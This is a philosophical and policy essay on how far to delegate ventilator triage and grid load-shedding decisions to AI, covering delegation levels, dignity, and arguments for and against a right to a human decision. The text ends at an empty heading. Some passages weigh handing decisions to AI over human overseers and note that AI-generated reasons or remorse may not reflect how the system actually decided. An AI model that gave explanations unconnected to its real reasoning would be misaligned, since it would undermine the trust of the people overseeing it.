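# Human judgment and AI in medical and infrastructure emergencies: dignity, autonomy and the limits of delegation

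## Who decides in a crisis, and what it means to hand a decision to AI

In some emergencies, there is not enough of a vital resource for everyone who needs it. A hospital runs out of ventilators in a pandemic, or a storm takes down a transmission line and the grid can no longer supply a whole city. Someone then has to decide who goes without, usually quickly and with poor information. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already estimate which patients will survive and which power lines will overload, and some recommend what to do next. People disagree about how much more these systems should be allowed to do. Some think a human must make such decisions, however accurate the AI is. Others think AI should decide wherever it does so better than people. A third view is that AI should advise while people keep control.

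Hospitals and control rooms divide crisis decisions among committees, point scores and automatic switches, and seldom leave one person on the spot to weigh the whole matter. AI therefore enters a process that people have already partly delegated.

### Rationing treatment

Triage means ranking patients for treatment when there is not enough time, staff or equipment for all. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In ex-ante triage, doctors decide before treatment starts who gets the last bed. In ex-post triage, they stop one patient's treatment so that a newcomer with a much better chance can have the equipment.

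The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), guidance from a US advisory body, describes three stages of strain on a hospital. In the first, the hospital copes with its usual space, staff and supplies. In the second, it improvises, but patients still get care that works about as well as normal. Crisis standards of care apply only in the third, when improvising fails and normal care for everyone is impossible, so a busy night alone does not justify them. These standards are rules, adopted in advance, for allocating treatment. Under them, the aim changes from doing the best for each patient to doing the best for the population.

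Countries differ on who should apply the rules. In northern Italy in February 2020, doctors made life-and-death choices at the bedside and reported great distress. American planners wanted to spare their clinicians this. According to *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, more than half of US states had published guidelines for allocating ventilators by May 2020, and rationing plans mostly gave the task to triage officers or committees who were not treating the patients. Israel's national guidelines, translated into English in *Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues, 2020), leave the decision to a senior intensive-care specialist after consultation with another specialist. A triage committee of a doctor, a nurse, an ethicist and a member of the clergy can only advise.

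Most American plans also use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems and adds the grades into a score from 0 to 24, with higher scores for worse function. Once intensive care is overwhelmed, crisis standards across the United States drop first-come, first-served and favour the patients most likely to survive, which in practice means those with low SOFA scores, as *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* explains. A committee can then do much of its ranking by arithmetic. The Israeli commission issued a different scoring tool and warned that it was no substitute for an experienced clinician's judgement.

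Practice on the wards often departed from the written plans. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 clinicians in four states during the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. One, in Idaho, reported that the hospital never activated its triage committee and that beds went to whoever arrived or phoned first. Others described rationing care alone at the bedside, which the plans were meant to prevent. The sample was small and many of the clinicians were recruited through colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common this was, but they do show that a written plan is weak evidence of who really decided.

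### Cutting power

Load shedding means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. *Managing periods of bulk power system instability*, by MRO, a regional body that oversees grid reliability in central North America, treats it as a last resort. Emergency plans have to identify in advance which areas to cut and which to spare because they house critical functions such as public safety.

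Sometimes no person gives the order to cut power. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, sometimes faster than an operator could respond. Utilities therefore install relays that sense the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in steps as it drops through preset levels. NERC, the body that writes North American grid standards, says in *Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-006-2* (2014) that the purpose is to stop the decline and preserve the system when all else has failed.

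In slower emergencies, a control-room operator cuts the power. MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* notes that if the shortage covers a wide area, operators can generally rotate the cuts so that no district stays dark throughout. They have less choice when the overload is local. On 25 May 2025, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, found that losing one more line near New Orleans could set off cascading blackouts. MISO ordered the utility Entergy to cut 500 megawatts (MW) and a neighbouring utility to cut a smaller amount, according to its *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

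It is hard to say who decided which customers lost power. MISO set the amount to cut and, loosely, the area, and Entergy's operators picked the lines. The operators were supposed to follow a ranking made in advance. Every year the company classifies its distribution feeders, the lines that serve particular neighbourhoods, by how much their customers matter to public safety, and the most critical are to be cut last. According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), the staff who work feeder by feeder had cut only 75 MW after six minutes, so the transmission controllers told them to stop and opened larger breakers upstream. The controllers chose those breakers by how much each would relieve the strained line, how many megawatts it carried, and whether opening it would make the problem worse. Which customers it served was not one of the criteria. Entergy defends its operators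 and blames a late, vague order. It had little reason to volunteer that the ranking was dropped, which makes that part of its account easier to believe.

### Predicting, judging and choosing

Any decision about who goes without treatment or service has three parts. The first is predicting what will happen under each option. The second is judging what matters, such as saving the most lives, saving the most years of life, or giving everybody an equal chance. The third is choosing, which commits the hospital or utility to one option and gives the people affected someone to hold to account.

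A physician in Minnesota whom Butler and colleagues interviewed made a prediction, a judgement and a decision in a moment. Two patients were waiting for long-term acute care when one place opened up. The physician predicted that the patient of about 50 would recover better than the one of 80, and judged that this should determine who got the place. The physician sent the older patient to an ordinary ward, and described the choice as "me, in that moment, deciding I pick you."

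Researchers on automation usually divide the work differently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) repeats a well-known list of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The list has no separate stage for judging what matters. This may do no harm with an autopilot, because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, but in triage people disagree about what the aim should be.

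A survival score provides only a prediction, and the people who write triage rules decide how to use it. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies for allocating ventilators, most of them built on the SOFA score. A patient with a score of 8 gets one point under guidelines from Maryland, the best band, and two under guidelines from the University of Pittsburgh. Fewer points mean higher priority. The two groups may have read the survival data differently, but the Pittsburgh rule also takes a point off for essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery staff, for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival. The Pittsburgh group thought that people who had run a high risk of infection for the public's sake deserved some priority, a moral judgment that cannot be derived from a survival score.

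The same gap appears when patients tie. Pittsburgh breaks ties by age group, youngest first, and then by lottery. The University of California goes straight to a lottery. Saskatchewan considers pregnancy, then whether the patient is a health worker, then age. Even a perfect forecast would not replace these rules, because it could not decide between patients with identical chances. A better forecast would not have helped the Israeli commission either. Its members split about evenly on whether doctors may ever take a ventilator away from a patient whose chances have become slim, and they postponed the question.

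On the grid, prediction and judgement also happen at different times. Engineers predict overloads minute by minute, but Entergy judges whose supply matters most once a year. On 25 May, the prediction and the choice were made without using most of that judgement.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision means giving another agent or system the authority to make it, not just asking for information or advice. Engineers have long graded how much people delegate to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A recent successor, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grades the software's autonomy, meaning its independence, by the role left to the user. At the top level, the user can only watch and press an emergency off switch. Shneiderman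 objects to such scales because they suggest that more automation must always mean less human control, when a well-designed system can offer plenty of both. He is right about design, but for the narrower question of authority in hospitals and grids, a single scale with six levels is enough, provided it tracks only what a person must do before the machine's output takes effect.

At the lowest level of delegation, the machine supplies *information* without proposing what to do. For example, a hospital computer calculates and displays a patient's SOFA score, or a control-room program warns that one power line will overload if another fails.

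The second degree is *recommendation*. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes a triage system that the software company built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system assesses several courses of action against the priorities of the person in charge, of which survival is only one, and recommends one with reasons that person can challenge. Tests so far have used synthetic patients. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from daily grid operations, GridOptions, which was one of the first AI tools to reach a transmission control room. It gives operators several plans for relieving congested lines within the coming day, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the operators carry out whichever they prefer. Systems of these first two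 degrees are advisory AI, because a person may accept or reject what they offer.

Under a *default and a veto*, the system's decision takes effect unless a person objects in time. Triage software might assign beds at ten each morning unless the duty specialist objects by a quarter past, or a grid program might carry out its switching plan after two minutes unless the operator stops it. The specialist and the operator may see the same information as they would with a recommendation, but now their silence counts as consent. This is where autonomous AI begins, meaning a system whose output takes effect without a person approving the individual case. It is a separate question whether a brief veto leaves people with meaningful human control, in which the system follows human moral reasons and somebody who understands it answers for the result.

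People and machines can also *divide the cases*. A hospital might let software rank the patients whose priority is clear and send the close calls to its triage committee. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for infrastructure, in which the operator and the AI each observe, decide and act, and keep each other informed of who is doing what. A utility could let the AI reroute power on its own but have the operator decide on any step that cuts customers off. It matters who sorts the cases, because software that does the sorting also decides which ones get a person's attention.

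A machine *acting on preset rules* needs nobody at the moment of action. The standard grid example is the frequency relay. A medical example is the implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart when there is no time for anyone to intervene. The defibrillator doesn't choose between patients, though. The nearest example of a machine that does is a simulation by Walsh and colleagues, which ran each of the eight strategies 10,000 times on the records of 2,365 New York patients from spring 2020, allocating and withdrawing ventilators with no clinician approving any case. No patient's care depended on it, but a hospital could automate the same rules on a real ward. With preset rules, people make the judgments in advance and in general terms, and the machine makes the choice in each case.

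At the last degree the machine *acts on its own judgement*, and nobody has specified in advance how it should weigh the case in front of it. A hospital system at this degree would read the patients' records, compare them in ways that no protocol spells out, and assign the bed. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that was trained for fully autonomous control of a power grid and then used as an assistant. In that role it recommends actions in under three seconds, and an operator confirms one before anything happens. The same software can therefore operate at the second degree or the sixth. An organisation chooses the degree when it installs the system, and a more capable model does not by itself move a hospital or a utility up the scale.

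### Moral agency, dignity and autonomy

Arguments about how far to delegate decisions to AI involve three ideas that writers often confuse. The first is moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. It is a property of the decision-maker, one that a triage officer has and an electrical relay lacks.

Dignity is the equal worth of each person, which others can respect or fail to respect in how they treat them. Everyone affected by the decision has it, including a patient who loses a bed. Steinberg and colleagues insist that a low place in the ranking is never a judgment of the value of someone's life.

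Autonomy is a person's authority over their own life, including their medical treatment. Scarcity limits that authority. The Israeli commission observed that when there are too few ventilators, only patients who decline one are certain to have their wishes followed.

A decision can involve one of autonomy, dignity and moral agency without another. When a fair rule turns a patient away and a doctor explains the decision to her with care, her wishes have been overridden but her dignity has been respected. If a doctor approves whatever the computer recommends, the patient may get exactly the treatment she wanted, but the doctor has barely exercised any moral agency.

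### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

One intensive-care bed is free and two patients need it. With the bed, Anna, who is 68, has a 60 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive, and Ben, who is 41, has a 50 per cent chance. Without it, each has a chance of about 10 per cent. They arrived within minutes of each other, both want full treatment, and no other hospital can take either of them. The hospital's AI system produced these estimates, and it could also recommend a patient or assign the bed itself.

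A grid operator has ten minutes to cut 400 MW, or an overloaded line may bring down the whole region's supply. Cutting the district of Eastfield would be enough, and would take one step. But about 1,500 people there depend on home oxygen machines that run on mains power, and the control room does not know how many have a working battery. The operator could cut three other districts instead, but this would black out more households and use up most of the ten minutes. The control room's AI system, whose data do not include the oxygen machines, ranks cutting Eastfield as the best option based on speed and the number of households affected.

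## The view that a human being must decide

Suppose the hospital lets its AI system assign the bed, and it picks Anna, as every intensive-care specialist in the building would have. Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something has still gone wrong. She agrees with most critics of AI decisions that bias, errors and opacity are serious faults, but she argues that something would be missing even if engineers had fixed all of them.

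### Bearing the weight of a decision

She does not number her premises, but her main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some decisions put a person's life, health or liberty at stake, and the people who make them, such as doctors and judges, have duties to that person because of their role. In these decisions they owe the person recognition respect.
2. To show recognition respect here, a moral agent has to bear the weight of the decision.
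3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. Therefore, when an AI system decides, the person does not get the respect that the doctor or judge owed them, even if the answer is right.

In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall used the term "recognition respect" for the respect we owe someone simply because they are a person. We show it by taking into account that someone is a person when we decide how to treat them. It differs from esteem, since people esteem a good surgeon more than a bad one but owe both the same recognition respect.

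To bear the weight of a decision, someone has to do more than sign a form. They have to endorse the judgement for this particular patient, knowing what it will mean for that patient's life, and then communicate it. Susienka expects this to be uncomfortable, and writes that such a choice "ought not leave us cold". The Minnesota physician who remembered "deciding I pick you" bore that weight, unlike a clerk who reads out a computer's ranking. This problem differs from the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. Here the outcome may be fine and the doctor is easy to identify, but the doctor hasn't decided anything.

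Susienka's conclusion is stronger in the abstract on the journal's website than in the article itself. In the abstract, Susienka writes that a non-human decision "would itself be an injustice" in some cases. In the article, Susienka describes a risk of degrading human dignity and allows that using AI may sometimes still be the best option. The article's version is easier to defend, because a hospital can weigh a moral loss against other things but should not commit an injustice at all.

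### How much of this survives an emergency

Susienka's cases include a life sentence and a refusal to cover a life-saving treatment. She writes that they are not time-sensitive "in the same way" as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where events often move too fast for a person on the spot to retake control. In a hospital that has run out of ventilators, there is less time to decide than in Susienka's cases but more than in a self-driving car.

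Time pressure affects some parts of bearing the weight more than others. A doctor can explain a decision to the patient hours later without much loss. Looking into the patient's circumstances takes at least minutes. Owning the decision takes hardly any time, as the Minnesota physician's split-second choice shows. Nearly the whole argument applies to Anna and Ben, since a specialist can walk to both bedsides. It applies less well to a motorway pile-up with thirty casualties, and not at all to the implanted defibrillator or the grid's frequency relay. Nobody can owe a patient a response that no human being is quick enough to give. The engineers who set the defibrillator's thresholds do bear some weight, but only for patients in general, and she wants someone to bear it for this particular patient.

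A tired doctor with six patients and one bed may also decide without properly considering any of them. Such a decision lacks the qualities that were supposed to make human decisions valuable. A defender of the view can answer that hospitals control much of this pressure. The Israeli guidelines, for example, have the deciding specialist consult another one, which allows a little more thought.

### Committees that never meet the patient

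The triage committees in most American plans may never meet the patients they rank. They exist partly to spare clinicians the distress of choosing, but Susienka thinks somebody ought to feel something close to that distress. Either her argument is sound and these plans were failing patients before anyone proposed using AI, or the plans were decent and patients can do without much of what she says they need.

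She does not discuss triage committees, but her article suggests an answer. She writes that recognition also fails when the weight is so spread out that nobody acknowledges carrying it. By that test, a committee fails if it reads the ranking off a sheet, but passes if it discusses each patient, can depart from the ranking, and sends a member to answer to the family. This seems the right answer, but it means her argument is about how a decision is made rather than about AI in particular, since a paper score sheet can deprive patients of recognition just as software can.

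Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), bioethicists in Lithuania, offer a different reply in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They accept that teams, consultants and protocols have long shared responsibility for medical decisions, but they argue that AI adds opacity. Each member of a team can in principle explain their contribution, and the others can question and overrule it. When an opaque system supplies the central step, nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made. This distinguishes a triage committee from a black-box model, but not from a program that adds up SOFA points by a published rule, since anyone can check that calculation by hand.

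Susienka also objects to statistics as such. She wants "a judgment about my case" instead of a report on people who resemble her in a few respects, and she writes that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability. That can't be right as it stands. Anna's 60 per cent comes from the records of similar patients, but an experienced doctor's hunch comes from similar patients too, and neither would be useful if we could learn nothing about Anna from them. A person at the bedside can add something the records leave out, for example that Ben's lung disease is an old misdiagnosis nobody corrected. That is a good reason to have someone look, but it concerns accuracy, and a better record would also fix the problem.

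### The duty of carers

The medical form of the argument rests on the encounter between a carer and a sick person. Omeljančiuk and colleagues take it from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a doctor publicly promises to use medical skill for the patient's good. Keeping that promise means answering three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two, but the third takes practical wisdom, including the ability to see when to depart from a protocol.

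They also draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that the face of a suffering person makes a demand on whoever sees it. An algorithm processes the signs of pain but does not feel this demand. The Hastings Center Report essay *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses in the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* similarly argues that AI should not replace nurses' moral agency, because patients come to hospital to be heard, seen and valued by skilled professionals.

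Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that a person cannot say no to a sufferer who asks for help, but a triage officer has to refuse someone. Anna and Ben make the same demand, and seeing their faces doesn't help the officer choose between them. It might even mislead the officer, since a patient who can talk makes more of an impression than one under sedation.

The duty is more relevant after the choice has been made. Ben still needs somebody to tell him, treat his pain and stay with him, and the staff would owe him this even if a machine had made the decision. Susienka thinks the person who tells him must also have made the choice, because merely reporting an AI's output does not amount to taking responsibility for it. This argument has some merit, since Ben is likely to ask why he didn't get the bed, and a messenger who had no part in the decision can give him the reasons but cannot answer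 for them.

### Endorsing the machine's answer

Perhaps a hospital could meet the demand by having a doctor endorse what the AI proposes. Susienka's wording suggests this, since she asks for a human agent who takes responsibility for "endorsing this judgment for this person". Suppose the system recommends Anna, and the specialist sees both patients, agrees, and explains the decision to Ben. The premises allow this, so the view is compatible with advisory AI, provided the specialist really endorses the recommendation. It rules out a system whose recommendation takes effect unless a specialist objects by a deadline, because letting the deadline pass is not endorsement.

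She doubts that doctors' endorsement would remain genuine for long. Doctors feel pressure to conform, and a hospital that bought the system to save time will not want them reconsidering every case. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in 2019 that human overseers may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control. These are predictions about behavior, so evidence could support or refute them.

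To really endorse the system's recommendation, a doctor must have her own reason for agreeing and be ready to refuse if she finds a reason against it. Her reason can be that "Anna is more likely to live, and that is what we agreed should count," even if the figure came from software, but it cannot just be that "the system ranked Anna first." By this test, she does not need to redo the machine's calculations to respect Ben, just as she does not need to repeat the laboratory's blood tests.

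### Whether a machine can judge morally

Susienka supports her claim that AI cannot bear the weight of a decision partly with literature on weapons. In 2015, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that moral judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination, or perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, and that robots cannot have these even in principle. They also argued that a machine that did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons. Most people would feel uneasy about a soldier who shot only legitimate targets but didn't care why they were legitimate. The point about reasons suits Susienka's argument better than the point about ability, because she grants that the AI may get the answer right.

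In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines a man named Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another decade in worse health. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give, follows it, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, yet nobody thinks less of Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage, or of Charles, who lets a good garage decide how to repair his car.

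If the garage turns out to be wrong, Charles can console himself that he took the best advice available, but Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Sparrow concludes that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that arithmetical and mechanical problems do not. In his view, a machine has no moral problems of its own, because guilt could not ruin its life. It also can't give advice with moral authority, which depends partly on the life an adviser has led.

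But Adam is deciding about his own father, whereas triage officers are supposed to be interchangeable. Two officers who apply the same rules to the same patients should reach the same result, whatever their life stories. In that respect allocating a ventilator resembles mending Charles's car. The remorse is still personal, because an officer who overlooked something about Ben could not pass the guilt on to a score. Sparrow also thinks that the people who design or use an AI system remain responsible for whatever it does. If he is right, somebody is always responsible for what happens to Ben, and Susienka's complaint must be that they have not accepted that responsibility.

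In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, Frank DeVita (2025), of New York University's Center for Bioethics, is more sceptical about what machines can do. He imagines a pile-up that sends more casualties to an emergency room than its staff can treat. The doctors go back and forth between the facts and the moral claims, revising their judgements as the scene changes. He thinks this mixture of facts and moral claims is too complex to compute. People learn to handle it by living among other people, and he calls what they learn relational moral knowledge.

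DeVita considers a rival proposal from Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who would train AI on surveys of people's moral judgements, corrected for bias and constrained by ethical rules. For instance, age and waiting time would count in deciding who gets a kidney, but race would not. He answers that a list of relevant features does not determine how to weigh them, and that what most people would choose may still be wrong. Both points are fair, but they apply to the doctors too. A hospital could settle the weights by vote and let software apply them. The argument from complexity is a forecast about engineering, and such forecasts about the limits of AI have often been wrong lately. Susienka's argument does not depend on that forecast, because it requires only the claim that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its answer.

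### Descriptions and evaluations

In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) argues that machines may produce descriptive outputs but that people should not delegate evaluative ones to them. Descriptive outputs are about how things are, such as a patient's SOFA score of 8 or a 60 per cent survival rate among similar patients. Evaluative outputs are about how things ought to be, such as that Anna should have the bed.

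He gives four reasons. First, nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. A hospital can compare survival forecasts with who survived, but nothing that happens later will show whether Anna should have had the bed. Second, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Third, delegating evaluation would put machines in a position to change our values. Fourth, the quality of an evaluation depends on the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide. A summary of one of his talks, published by the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence, describes it as a severe breakdown of human control when opaque machines tell people how the world ought to be.

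Robbins's point about measurement is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he wants. A hospital can check whether software has applied the hospital's own rule correctly. If people have already agreed to favour whoever is more likely to survive, "Anna first" does little more than describe the patients' chances in evaluative words. His distinction therefore seems to allow preset rules but rule out a machine that acts on its own judgement. It also creates a problem for some advisory AI. Kitware's triage system recommends a course of action, which appears to be an evaluation, whereas GridOptions mostly lists plans with their advantages and drawbacks. To satisfy Robbins, a hospital might have to remove the recommendation from the screen and leave the survival figures.

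His point about considerations has weakened, since language models can now generate reasons for almost any recommendation, though those reasons may not be what produced it. People have a similar problem, according to Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) argues that judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and that those who respond rationally to the uncertainty will not generally give an explanation that matches how they decided. The ability to give an explanation is therefore a poor reason to prefer people.

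But Cox also partly supports Robbins. Designers usually fix a machine's objective, which can stop it from accounting for doubt about whether that objective is right. Anyone programming a machine to allocate ventilators, for instance, would have had to decide whether to allow withdrawing them, the question that the Israeli commission postponed.

### Could a future AI bear the weight?

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. Such a machine, if built, might be able to bear the weight of a decision. Susienka replies that AI agents' growing independence is no reason to expect self-reflection or recognition from them. Even if they developed both, she adds, they would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another.

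Susienka's point about obligations is puzzling. A doctor acquires duties to a hospital's patients simply by taking a job there. If a machine could take a job, in the sense of committing itself to the patients, it is hard to see why it would not acquire those duties too. Susienka's point about shared vulnerability is stronger, since doctors know they could one day be the patient waiting for a bed. But a being that could never fall ill might still understand what illness means to those who can.

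Sparrow doubts that anyone could know whether a machine's remorse was genuine. He argues that we see remorse in people's faces and bodies and do not normally infer it from evidence, whereas no amount of output could settle the question for a machine. If a machine did convince us, he suspects, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. Even if one rejects parts of this argument, a hospital cannot take a system's words as evidence of remorse, because a system trained on human writing can produce fluent expressions of remorse whether or not it feels any. Unless somebody finds a better test, a hospital that treats the system as a moral agent may be giving Ben only the appearance of respect. This is a strong reason not to rely on the moral agency of present systems, but it does little to show that no machine could ever have any.

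### Trading recognition for survival

Insisting on a human decision does no harm when the AI and the doctors would choose the same patient, but it can when the doctors choose worse. Take 100 pairs of patients like Anna and Ben, and suppose everyone agrees that the aim is to save as many people as possible. If the bed always goes to the patient with the better chance, about 70 people survive: 60 of those who got a bed and 10 of those who did not. If it always goes to the other patient, about 60 survive. Doctors who pick the patient with the worse chance half the time will save about 65, so insisting on a human decision means that about five more people die.

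Someone who does not yet know which patient in a pair she will be has a 32.5 per cent chance of survival if a human decides and a 35 per cent chance if the AI does. Some people might accept the lower chance to have a human decide their case, but it is hard to believe that many would, and harder still if the gap were wider.

Susienka does not claim that they should. She accepts that AI may be the best option all things considered, and that people whose group has suffered biased treatment might prefer a machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that large enough benefits could outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons. But she can reply that something may still have worth even if people are willing to trade it away. Hungry people will put up with humiliation to get food because hunger is so bad, but the humiliation still matters. A hospital that can offer both an accurate forecast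 and a person who takes responsibility should offer both.

That reply works as long as patients can have both. When human involvement leads to more deaths, a defender must either accept them or let a large enough benefit override the requirement that a human decide. Susienka in effect takes the second position, and leaves the question of how large the benefit must be to public deliberation.

### What the decision-makers lose

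Susienka also argues that handing decisions to machines diminishes the people who should have made them. People keep their capacity for moral judgement by using it, and applying a rule to real cases keeps them asking whether the rule is any good. If machines apply the rules, people may stop asking. In time they may come to believe they have nothing to contribute, which she regards as beneath their dignity. She takes the idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who warned in 1937 that democracies break down when citizens feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility".

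Her point about rules matters most for triage. A triage officer who must give a bus driver priority over a retired teacher under Pittsburgh's rule on essential workers may decide that the rule is wise, or may find it indefensible and tell the people who wrote it. Software could apply the same rule thousands of times without anyone considering whether it is right.

Others worry about the loss of skill. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of scholars that the Vatican convened, describes people losing abilities as they come to depend on apps, or never acquiring them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues see the same danger for young clinicians, who may never learn to reason well enough to catch an AI's mistakes. But ventilator rationing is rare, so most doctors have little skill at it to lose, and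 a system that a hospital uses twice in twenty years is unlikely to corrode anyone's character. Susienka concedes that the damage may be less acute in a one-off case. The argument is stronger against systems that assign beds every day and continue to do so in a disaster.

Keeping doctors in charge for their own good is also morally uncomfortable. If a machine would save more patients, some patients who could have been saved would die so that staff could exercise their moral capacities. A defender of this view would have to reply that patients benefit too, because a hospital needs people who can recognise a bad rule. That is a reason to have clinicians review the machine's decisions and practise making their own, but it does not by itself show that a doctor should have the final say over Anna and Ben.

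### A moral right to a human decision

If doctors and judges owe people a human decision, those people arguably have a right to one. Susienka concludes that, whatever the law provides, people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She names John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as fellow advocates of this right, but she is mistaken about Huq.

The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that we rightly care about how a decision is made as well as whether it is correct. He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether a person or a machine produced it. A defendant sent to prison by a robot judge loses something even if the robot is less biased than a human judge. Citizens who judge one another have a reciprocal relationship, but a machine does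 not share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decision as a human judge can.

Triage partly resembles both diagnosis and sentencing. Estimating Anna's chances is like diagnosis. Refusing Ben is more like sentencing, because an institution decides what will happen to a person's life, but nobody is judging Ben's conduct. Tasioulas mentions faster and more effective triage among the good things AI might help physicians do.

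Tasioulas has another reason for leaving some decisions to people. Values such as fairness and mercy may not be measurable on a single scale, so several answers can be equally reasonable, and people express and develop their characters by choosing among them. This argument is more appealing for the choice of a career than for an emergency in which Ben's survival depends on the character of whoever is on duty, where a lottery would be fairer. He recognizes the appeal of treating like cases alike, and does not claim that either consistency or the expression of character must always take priority.

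In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects any general right of this kind. He examines several possible grounds for it, including accuracy, the wish to take part in a decision and the wish to hear reasons, and finds none sufficient. Contrary to the usual argument, he suggests that a machine may harm a person's dignity less than a human would, because a powerful stranger who ranks someone in a few minutes may humiliate or simply dislike them, while an impersonal machine does neither.

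Anyone whom an official has treated with contempt will see the force of this argument. It also concerns large systems such as welfare offices and criminal courts, and Huq says it rests on plausible assumptions, not on evidence. Susienka could answer that being spared contempt is not the same as receiving respect. An official who sneers at Ben denies him the respect that another official could have given, and a machine can't give him that respect at all. Philosophers can't settle for Ben whether that matters more than being spared the sneer.

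Huq also considers a more modest right to have a human being review a machine's decision afterwards. He recalls Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. But he warns that reviewers may add more mistakes than they remove. In triage, a right to a human decision is also worth little unless a person intervenes before the machine's choice takes effect. By the time anyone reviews Ben's case, Anna may have been in the bed for hours, and giving it to him would mean stopping her treatment.

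Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every count, including dignity, and looks for other ways to foster human agency. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq's article as a case for replacing the right to a human decision with a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Under such a right, Ben would have to show that a person would have decided better, not just that a machine had turned him away.

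## The view that AI should decide where it does better

If Ben has a right to the better decision, whether a person or an AI makes it, then a hospital may sometimes have to let its AI system assign the bed. People who want AI to decide wherever it does better are asking for this, and some of them would go well beyond hospitals. A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing decisions over because AI systems will probably be more virtuous than people, much better at deciding, and quicker when events move fast. The case for using AI in triage requires much less, because a system that allocates ventilators does not have to be virtuous if it saves more people.

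### More lives saved

If a community has agreed that triage should save as many lives as possible, a hospital owes its patients the method that does this best. If AI deciding alone saves more people than doctors do, with or without the AI's advice, then keeping a doctor in charge means that more patients die, and only something more important than those lives could justify it. The argument applies only where AI does decide better, which has to be measured.

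In an invented example, 1,000 pairs of patients like Anna and Ben each have one bed between them. Doctors pick the patient with the better chance of survival in 600 pairs, and the AI does so in 800. On the odds given for Anna and Ben, about 660 people survive if the doctors decide and about 680, or 20 more, if the AI does.

The AI saves 20 more of the 2,000 patients than doctors do, or one more life for every 50 decisions, which raises the average chance of survival from 33 to 34 per cent. A patient could reasonably give up that percentage point to have a person decide, even though it seems implausible that 50 human decisions are together worth more than one life. If the AI saved 100 more people per 1,000 decisions, she would be giving up five points, which would be much harder to defend. Patients will also disagree, and a hospital cannot satisfy both patients in a pair when one wants a doctor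 to decide and the other wants the AI. If most patients would rather have the extra point, a hospital that insists on doctors is lowering their chance of survival for something they do not want.

Letting doctors overrule the AI improves on the AI alone only if the doctors are right in more than half the cases where they overrule it. Suppose the doctors' mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. The doctors and the AI will then disagree about 440 of the pairs, and the AI will be right in 320 of these and the doctors in 120, or about a quarter. The total falls back to 660 if the doctors overrule the AI every time they disagree, and would rise to 692 if they could overrule it only when they are right. Andrea Berber (2023), a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, asks in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* how far it is rational for people to stick to their own judgement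 against a system that errs much less often. She adds that supervision takes time, which some patients don't have.

### Like cases alike

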